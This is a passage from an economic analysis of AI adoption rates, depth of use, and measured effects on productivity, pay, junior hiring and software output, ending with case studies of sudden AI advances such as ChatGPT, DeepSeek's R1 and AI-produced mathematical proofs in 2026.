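The American economy is similarly lopsided. Allen notes that companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. The table below lists the main adoption rates. Nearly all are from late 2025 or January 2026, so growth over time explains little of the difference between them.

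| Source | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms | Used in producing goods or services in the last two weeks | 10 |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms | Used in any business function in the last two weeks | 18 |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32 |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers | Use generative AI for their job | 41 |
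| Gallup | Employees | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 46 |
| Ramp | Businesses in its payment data | Paid for an AI product that month | 47 |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by employment | Use language models | 54 |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms, weighted by employment | Use any of seven technologies | 78 |
| McKinsey (97 countries, mid-2026) | Respondents' organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90 |

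The 32% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a longer questionnaire that the Census Bureau sent out that winter. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78% is the difference in which firms each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers. But weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Another 24 points are the difference between the Atlanta Fed's figure for all seven technologies and its figure for language models alone.

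That leaves a gap of 22 points, between 32% and 54%. The subtraction is rough because the Census question covers more than language models. Several things could explain the gap. The Census Bureau asks only about the last two weeks. About one in ten of its respondents say they don't know, while a senior executive may know more about the whole firm. Allen also suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI. Executives who agree to be surveyed may also run firms that differ from others of the same size.

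The share of workers who use AI is more useful for comparing national gains than the share of firms that do, because a bank with 1,000 staff contributes more to output than a café does. But most of these rates don't measure how intensively AI is used.

### How deeply people use it

Gallup's surveys separate daily users from occasional ones. The table combines Gallup's latest results with earlier ones from the North State Journal and from two Gallup articles by Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

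| American employees (%) | Any use | A few times a week or more | Daily | Daily users as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| August 2025 | 45 | 23 | 10 | 22 |
| Late 2025 | 46 | About 25 | 12 | 26 |
| February 2026 | 50 | 28 | 13 | 26 |
| August 2026 | 53 | 32 | 16 | 30 |

Daily use of AI doubled in little more than a year, while use at any frequency grew by a third, so a rising share of users use it every day.

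In other surveys, too, about a quarter to a third of AI users use it daily, although estimates of the total number of users differ. In the quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues, 12% of workers used AI every day in November 2025, or 29% of those who used it at all. A survey that Allen cites put daily use at 33% of users in December. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the last week, while 30% hadn't used it at all that week.

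Even regular users of AI may not spend much time on it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives aren't typical workers, and these figures don't include the work that AI agents do alone.

Measuring AI use by task avoids that problem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of the Americans who do a given task use AI for it. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, and in 40% at least half do. But at least half of the people who do a task use AI for it in less than 3% of tasks.

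The pattern among firms is similar. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the Census questionnaire, which included finance, marketing and human resources. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and concluded that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

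Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern for other recent technologies. But a national average can be low even when a few parts of the economy use AI intensely. If 3% of tasks included most of software development, shallow use across the rest of the economy would be weak evidence of how fast AI could change AI research.

### Schools, hospitals and government offices

In early October 2026, 27.6% of American businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. The sector's average lead shrank from 2.9 percentage points in the first twelve weeks of the new Census question to 1.8 points in the twelve weeks to October.

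These figures are a poor guide to AI use in hospitals, because the sector also includes child-care centres, and doctors' offices far outnumber hospitals. Nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A doctor's office that uses AI to write up consultations also counts the same as one that uses it to help diagnose patients. Much of the use is probably for paperwork, since few of the American doctors in the survey described earlier asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

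Liability could help explain that division. A receptionist can correct a letter that an AI system drafts badly, but if the system misses a tumour, someone must be held liable for the harm. A hospital may reasonably avoid using AI for diagnosis until the law and its insurers are clear about who that is. However, habit and distrust would produce the same pattern, and the adoption rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

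New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026 (*Education Week*, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students. Such bans reduce schools' use of AI more than students' use, because students can still use it on their phones and at home. In Europe, the European Data Portal describes the generation now in school as among the most active users of generative AI. A country's students could therefore use AI every evening even if its schools had no official use of it.

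Much of the data excludes government offices. The Census Bureau's business survey leaves out public administration, so its 25% figure describes only the American private sector. Surveys of workers can include civil servants, but a clerk may use a chatbot to edit emails without the office changing how it handles benefit claims.

Procurement will probably slow that larger change. Suppose a tax office needs 18 months to specify, tender and approve a system, and then keeps it for five years. On average, the office will be using a system it began choosing four years earlier. A private firm that subscribes by the month can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Long contracts made sense when software changed slowly, and they protect the public from waste and favouritism, but rapid progress in AI means they leave an office using outdated models. An office could shorten the delay and keep the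 safeguards by buying access to whichever approved model is best at the time, instead of one particular system.

An employer that forbids AI on confidential records can stop an official project, but employees may still use their own accounts. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which much workplace use of AI happened without managers' knowledge or approval. In a hospital or benefits office, such use could expose private records without redesigning the service. A rule that names permitted tools and uses would carry less of that risk than a ban that staff ignore.

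A breakthrough would ease some of these constraints more than others. A more reliable model could reduce worries about liability because it would make fewer errors. But it wouldn't shorten a tender, and might lengthen one if officials had to assess unfamiliar risks.

### Is growth speeding up or slowing down?

Small changes in the data can mislead. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use among large American companies falling from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Willison updated the chart a year later. The rate for companies of the same size, measured with a broader survey question, had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

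Averaging six surveys at a time removes much of this noise, because each average covers all six panels once. The next table gives these averages for all businesses, using Kent Applied's figures up to the "Super Intelligence" rewording. It also shows the speed, r, of the logistic curve that would produce each rise, for two possible ceilings.

| Twelve weeks of surveys ending | Businesses using AI (%) | Rise (points) | Speed r if ceiling is 100% | Speed r if ceiling is 50% |
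|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9 | – | – | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8 | 1.9 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

On an ordinary S-curve, r would stay constant, but here it more than doubled with either ceiling, so adoption among American firms sped up more than the curve predicts. The last row is less certain than the others because the Census Bureau was due to replace its whole sample in late July, but r had already risen from 0.30 to 0.51 before then.

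The old series shows an earlier acceleration. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to it and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. He estimated the date of the break from the data, so the result describes the curve but doesn't prove that something happened that month. Eurostat's series also accelerated, rising 0.4 points over the two years to 2023, then 5.4 points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025.

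Better models could explain the faster growth of 2026, since stronger ones appeared in late 2025 and early 2026. Competition, falling prices or new AI features in software that firms already had could also explain it.

The share of workers who use AI at all is growing more slowly. Gallup's figure rose by about 9.5 points a year between 2023 and mid-2025, and by 8 points in the year to August 2026. If everyone will eventually use AI at work, r fell from about 0.46 to 0.32. If the ceiling is 70%, r hardly changed (0.57 and 0.55), and growth is slowing only because fewer potential users remain. Such a ceiling is plausible, since some cleaners, cooks and builders may have little use for today's AI at work. But the evidence for it comes from a handful of surveys, and capable robots could raise the ceiling.

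Daily use is at an earlier stage. It rose from 10% to 16% of employees in the year to August 2026, a speed of 0.54 if the ceiling is 100%. That is close to the 0.51 required in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. However, their measure of diffusion is stricter, because a daily user may still do most suitable tasks without AI.

Workers, daily users and firms are at different points on their adoption curves. This is roughly the order Narayanan and Kapoor described, in which individuals try a product first and organisations adapt to it later. A government that looked only at the slowing growth in the number of people who use AI at all could conclude that diffusion was nearly over, even as adoption by firms was speeding up.

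Businesses expect AI adoption to slow. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% expect to be using AI within six months, up from the 25.0% that use it now. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that would be a speed of about 0.33 per year, half the latest rate. If adoption instead continues at the latest rate, the share will be between 31% and 32% by May 2027.

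## What AI use has done to output, jobs and household welfare

By late 2026 about a quarter of American firms and half of American employees used AI, but its effects on output and pay are much harder to find. AI may do little for most of its users, or it may be a successful general-purpose technology in its early years, when effects can be hard to find partly because of how statisticians measure productivity.

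### The productivity J-curve

Before a firm benefits from a new technology, staff have to retrain, managers have to redesign jobs, and programmers have to connect the new system to old records. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, treat this work as an investment, because a firm pays for it now and expects a return later, as it would with a new building. National accounts include a new building in output but leave out most of the value of a redesigned workflow. They still count the hours people spent on the redesign, so measured productivity falls below its true level while firms reorganise.

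The error later reverses. A firm that has finished reorganising produces more with the same staff and equipment. Statisticians never recorded the reorganisation as investment, so they count the whole return on it as a rise in productivity. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

The table shows an invented firm with 100 staff, some of whom spend three years reorganising the firm around AI. The last column counts each reorganiser's work as one unit of output, which is about what that work costs the firm.

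| Year | Staff making products | Staff reorganising | Units per person making products | Measured productivity growth (%) | Growth if reorganisation counts as output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1.05 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 1.12 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.20 | 12.8 | 7.7 |

Official statistics would show a slump and then a boom, although the firm never became less productive. A full correction would also count the new workflow as capital, which would further lower the growth figures for the later years.

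In a 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this correction to the American economy. They estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. The gap was still widening by about 0.3% a year, decades after firms began to computerise. They judged that AI's effect on the statistics was small but growing.

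The J-curve is hard to refute because the upturn can take decades, so weak figures today would fit either a valuable technology or a worthless one. But researchers can check another implication of the theory, that firms adopting AI are putting real effort into reorganisation.

### Danish pay and hours

Denmark is a good place to study AI's effects on workers because its statistics agency can match survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks.

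Chatbot use was much higher where employers promoted it. Where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where they encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and trained their staff, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Chatbots also created work, such as checking their output and writing rules for their use. About 17% of users had taken on such tasks in workplaces where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere.

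None of this had changed average pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in adopters' earnings after ChatGPT's release with the change for similar people who had not adopted it. If adopters' pay had risen by 6% and other people's by 5%, the estimated effect would have been one percentage point. The actual estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and people who reported large benefits, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

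This precise result is strong evidence about pay and hours but weaker evidence about output. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms produced more. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which could have raised output or quality without raising anyone's pay. The method also misses any effects that adopters and non-adopters share equally, and the records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

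Some workers may have gained by changing occupation. Workers who adopted chatbots were more likely than others to have done so since chatbots arrived. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to raise average earnings. People often change jobs because they have been offered higher pay, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

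### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most worrying evidence on employment concerns early-career workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among early-career Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed work, as Fortune (2025) reported. If employment in the less exposed work had grown by 5%, the actual fall would be about 9%.

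Two findings suggest that AI contributed to the decline. The decline among young people appeared in occupations where AI mainly does tasks by itself, but not in those where it mostly helps a worker. It also remained after the three economists accounted for shocks that affected all of a firm's employees, such as a rise in interest rates that hurt technology companies.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, and they also knew which employers had taken up chatbots. The decline was no steeper in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, though it should have been if chatbots were replacing junior staff. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences in hiring, departures or total employment between these workplaces and others.

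This seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI on junior hiring. In the comparison workplaces, 40% of workers used chatbots even though their employers did nothing to encourage it. A firm could also stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because it expects to need fewer of them soon. And chatbots in 2024 could do much less of a junior programmer's job than agents could in 2026.

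American evidence from early 2026 is also mixed. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found signs of slower hiring of young people. Fortune (2026) reported that this slowdown was only just statistically significant. Unemployment is a poor measure of this harm, because a graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to university isn't counted as unemployed.

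Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use AI heavily, including Anthropic's Claude models. The interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and often said AI was most valuable where they had reorganised jobs around it. These accounts fit the J-curve, though customers who agree to talk to their supplier are probably more satisfied than most.

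### From writing code to shipping it

Records of who adopted AI can mislead about its effects if keen or able people adopt it first, a problem that random assignment avoids. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers in total. A randomly chosen group got an assistant that suggests code as they type, and they completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The trials show that the assistant raised the output of the developers who received it, but they don't show whether the companies' customers ended up with more or better software.

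Two newer studies follow the gains further, though without random assignment. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

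AI accounts for at least part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed changes common to all developers in the same month. They estimated that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its former level. The effect on the whole company could be anywhere between that and the full 2.1 times, because AI may also have caused some of the shared increase they removed, for example through automated reviewers.

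Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers became more experienced with it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Part of this difference may arise because people with a lot to write have more reason to use AI. The gain was 44% in code collections that the company had started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest this could explain why an earlier trial found that experienced programmers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. Old code seems to limit the gains from AI somewhat as old factory buildings limited the gains from electric motors.

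Three stronger Claude models came out during the study, and AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of the releases. This is only weak evidence against the value of better models, because just 36 developers were still not using AI by the last release. Improvements in automated review may also have benefited both groups.

Reviewing the extra code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. AI systems reviewed 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% by the end, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, however, such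 as code that nobody understands. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. It compares each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users use AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

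| Stage of production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

A developer who writes 17 times as much code publishes only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage, such as deciding what to build and checking the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, half the value Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole economy, which means human work limits output more. If writing code took half of a team's effort and then no longer took any, the team's output could rise to four times its original level at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to two and a half times at 0.25.

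Release counts probably exaggerate how much of the gain disappears, because a team that publishes monthly updates will still publish twelve a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. Lines of code overstate the gain, since a program with 17 times as many lines is not 17 times as useful. Better tools did increase releases, by about 10% for autocomplete and another 20% for agents working alongside the programmer.

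Demirer and colleagues examined Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for free software. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, particularly in Apple's store and the Chrome store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. A rising share of new apps attracts hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for themselves, where much of AI's value could lie.

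In both studies, gains from AI at one stage did not fully carry through to the next. Inside one company, AI sped up writing until reviewers could not keep up. Across the market, developers shipped somewhat more software, but customers did not use more of it. The company's response shows that a bottleneck can move quickly when managers let machines do the checking.

### Anthropic as a case of very deep use

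Few organisations use AI as intensively as the companies that make it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer using staff records, logs of AI use, measures of output and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research division the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환.

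Engineers each made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025. Sales staff also closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts, though demand for Anthropic's products was rising fast, which makes selling easier. To separate AI's effect from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose considerably, and developers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by hand. As at the software company, people chose when to adopt, so some of the difference may reflect who they were and what they were working on.

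Human attention became the main limit. Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The share of chats about managing agents, rather than the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%.

At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical employees. Outside the technical departments, the junior share of new hires hardly changed. In an internal survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams said they had hired fewer people because of AI. But 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, notes that the company tripled in size in a year and that the number of technical jobs was still growing. If the technical departments also tripled, they would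 have employed twice as many juniors as before. A company that automated as much without growing would probably have had to reduce its junior staff.

Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measured, and it has not released the underlying data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism from researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* and questioned the motives behind the report, which came shortly before an expected stock market listing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects more specifically that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Six hours of agent work could be worth less than one hour of a good engineer's. Even so, the study is a useful description of deep use, and its account of the bottleneck matches what He and colleagues found at a company that had no say in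 their analysis.

### Company results and national productivity

Most companies have not seen such large effects. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported widespread use of AI but little effect on employment or on productivity measured in revenue, as Humlum and Vestergaard note. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness. If every accountancy firm can prepare tax returns at half the cost, competition may force them all to cut their prices, and the gain goes to their clients. Still, the executives' answers make it unlikely that AI has already transformed most firms.

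National productivity statistics are even less informative for now. In mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the share of work AI affects at 14% and diffusion across it at 10%. By their formula, if AI raised productivity by 35% wherever people used it, total factor productivity would be about 0.25% higher than without AI. Even if AI more than doubled productivity there, as in their extreme scenario for 2030, the effect would be less than 0.7%, built up over several years. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so a single year's growth can't show whether AI is raising productivity.

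### What households gain outside GDP

Much of AI's benefit to households would not appear in GDP even if it were large. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a lease instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but GDP falls by $200 unless the lawyer finds other work. Korinek and colleagues leave household use out of their scenarios and note that it lies largely outside GDP.

Economists can estimate what generative AI is worth to its users by asking how much money they would accept to give it up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this in 2025 and described the results in the *Wall Street Journal*. American users wanted an average of about $98 to go without it for a month. Across some 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion for 2024, or a third of one percent of GDP.

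That figure is probably too high as a measure of welfare. People generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and a few enthusiasts can raise an average a lot. The amount people demand can also depend on what others do. A student might want $100 to give up a chatbot while everyone else in the class keeps theirs, but much less if the whole class gave it up together. But use has grown and models have improved since 2024, so the value today could well be larger.

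In a comparison between countries, where these gains occur matters as much as their size. When a Danish family gets good free advice from an American chatbot, the benefit goes to Denmark, but neither country's GDP includes it. Countries that build no frontier models can therefore gain a good deal from household use, perhaps before their companies make any extra profit.

### A modest technology or an early stage?

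Korinek and colleagues give two possible explanations for why AI has had little effect on jobs so far. AI may be a modest technology whose effects will stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of a much larger change.

The Danish results are the best evidence that AI's economic effects are modest. Pay and hours had not changed after two years, even among daily users whose employers had invested in training. The J-curve can't explain this because it concerns errors in measuring output, not pay or hours. The executives' answers and the unused apps also support the modest view. People who hold it can accept that AI makes programmers much faster and still expect little from the rest of the economy, where fewer tasks resemble programming.

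The argument that AI use is still at an early stage rests more on trends than on the current size of its effects. At the software company, gains grew with accumulated use, so a study that stopped after a few months would have found only the initial 12% gain. Danish employers were making the kind of investment that the J-curve describes while using chatbots that couldn't complete long tasks alone. If only 1.4% of work involves AI, as Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply, even an excellent tool would probably have small national effects.

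The early-stage reading seems more plausible for software, where successive tools have already raised output. For most other work it remains a forecast. Evidence that firms that reorganised around AI had pulled ahead of similar firms that only bought subscriptions would support this reading. Researchers could test this in Denmark once they can link the country's surveys of AI use to company accounts from 2025 onwards. If the reorganised firms had still not pulled ahead by the end of the decade, it would be hard to keep attributing the delay to unmeasured investment.

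## What followed sudden advances in AI

Studies of output and jobs average over every AI model that people used during the study, so they can't isolate what one sudden advance did. The five cases below come closer to doing so, though all are famous and none faded after early promise.

| Case | How abrupt it was | Who could use it within months | What had to change first | What measurably followed |
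|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A new product overnight, on a slightly better model | Almost anyone online, except where OpenAI didn't offer it | Very little | Fewer questions on a programmers' forum, less work for freelance writers |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About 96% cheaper than its closest rival on release | Anyone online, and any organisation with suitable servers | Organisations needed servers and staff to run it | A record one-day loss for Nvidia, hundreds of hospital installations |
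| South Korea's rise in use, 2025 | Several improvements within about a year | Most Korean speakers | Little for individuals | 4.8 points more of the working-age population using AI |
| Mathematical proofs, autumn 2026 | A few weeks | Everyone could read the proofs, but few could use the models | Someone had to check the proofs | Famous problems solved, many results in computer science undermined |
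| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Months of private work, then one announcement | Two companies and the US government | The world has to replace its algorithms | Two companies brought their switch forward by years |

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was a breakthrough mainly because it made language models cheaper and easier to use. Its model was only a little better than ones programmers had been able to rent for months, but now anyone could type a question into a free web page and get a fluent answer.

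OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar forums in Russian and Chinese. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. This is good evidence that people changed their habits quickly, but it doesn't show whether they were better off. Programmers probably got faster answers, but the public archive of answers grew more slowly.

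Some clients also stopped hiring people. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) found that freelance writers on the website Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month after ChatGPT's release. A client who wants a product description can quickly switch from a freelancer to a chatbot. Employers with permanent staff have more to reorganize, and the Danish records described earlier show no average effect on pay or hours after two years.

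### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics tests, and DeepSeek charged about 96% less for its output. DeepSeek also published R1's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) under a licence that lets anyone download, run and change it.

A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The crash reflected a change in expectations, since few firms could have changed how they worked by then. By the summer, Nvidia's shares had reached new highs.

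R1 spread quickly through Chinese hospitals, which is the best counterexample to the idea that hospitals always adopt slowly. Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by early March, about six weeks after the release. Open weights made adoption easier because hospitals did not have to buy a foreign service and could run the model on their own servers without sending patients' records to anyone else.

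But China has about 38,000 hospitals, so 300 is less than 1% of them. A count of installations also doesn't measure how many doctors used the model or what they used it for. Zeng and colleagues worried that hospitals had adopted it too fast, because the model can produce plausible but false answers, and each hospital that runs its own copy has to keep it safe and secure. R1 shortened the time hospitals needed to install a capable model, but nobody has yet shown that patients did better.

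Local governments moved just as quickly. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "digital employees" running on DeepSeek's models to help draft and check documents and direct residents' requests to the right office. Such announcements are better evidence of enthusiasm than of changed services, because officials had an incentive to be seen using a model that had become a source of national pride.

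Outside China, R1 did best where American services were restricted or hard to pay for. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions. The chatbot was free and needed no credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it in Africa through partnerships with telecom firms. Few people used it in Israel and South Korea, which Microsoft attributes to popular alternatives. South Korea's privacy regulator had also suspended new downloads for about ten weeks in early 2025.

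DeepSeek could have a high share of a market in which few people use AI. In the second half of 2025, the share of working-age people using AI rose by 1.0 percentage point in the Global South, to 14.1%, and by 1.8 points in the Global North, to 24.7%. The gap widened despite the availability of a free and capable model, though it might have widened more without one.

### South Korea's rise in use

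South Korea had the largest rise in AI adoption of any country in that half-year, from 25.9% to 30.7%. Microsoft credits government policy, better Korean-language models and a viral image feature. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. In April 2025, Koreans filled social media with ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The trend brought in millions of first-time users, and Microsoft says many of them later tried other features.

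The timing can help separate these causes. Microsoft also reports that South Korea's user base has grown by more than 80% since October 2024. If so, the share was about 17% then, and it rose by about 9 points by the first half of 2025 and another 5 in the second half. Most of the growth therefore came before GPT-5's release in August and before the policies Microsoft lists, which date from July to November.

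GPT-4o and the pictures are therefore more likely explanations for the earlier growth. Microsoft dates GPT-4o's release to all users to April 2025, but OpenAI had offered it to free users, with limits, since May 2024. The main new feature that April was the image generator. If it caused the growth, more people started using AI because of a feature with little economic value than because of a perfect exam score. But half-yearly figures are too coarse to prove this, and the image craze would have affected both halves of 2025.

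South Korea's climb from 25th to 18th in the world was smaller than it sounds, because the countries ranked 18th and 25th at the end of 2025 were only 2.9 points apart.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Earlier in 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture in geometry about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard still thought AI couldn't produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense.

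Seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the agents showed that the equations describing how fluids flow can sometimes "blow up". Scientific American explains that in a blow-up, the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points, which can't happen in nature. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts, which solved or advanced 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

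Checking the proofs could have delayed all this by years, since experts may need months to trust a long one. OpenAI's agents avoided much of the delay by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the October papers came with Lean code. Few other professions have a comparable way to check work, so mathematics is a poor guide to how fast a breakthrough would spread in medicine or law.

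The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October was a major theoretical result that changed little in practice. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The best known methods took about 1.31^n steps, which still grows exponentially. According to the hypothesis, exponential growth was unavoidable, but OpenAI's AI found a method that avoids it.

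Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments have now lost their support. But no software became faster that week. As an invented example, suppose a new method took 2^(10n / log₂ n) steps. It would take fewer steps than a 1.31^n method only for puzzles with more than about 50 million variables, which neither method could finish in the lifetime of the universe. Practical gains will depend on whether people, or AI systems, can turn the idea into a method that is fast on puzzles of ordinary size.

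Everyone had access to the proofs at once. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler versions within days. Not everyone had access to the models that found the proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes trying the publicly available GPT-5.5 on one of his favourite open problems, which he had left unfinished in 2016. The model made little progress. A month later, a researcher sent him OpenAI's proof.

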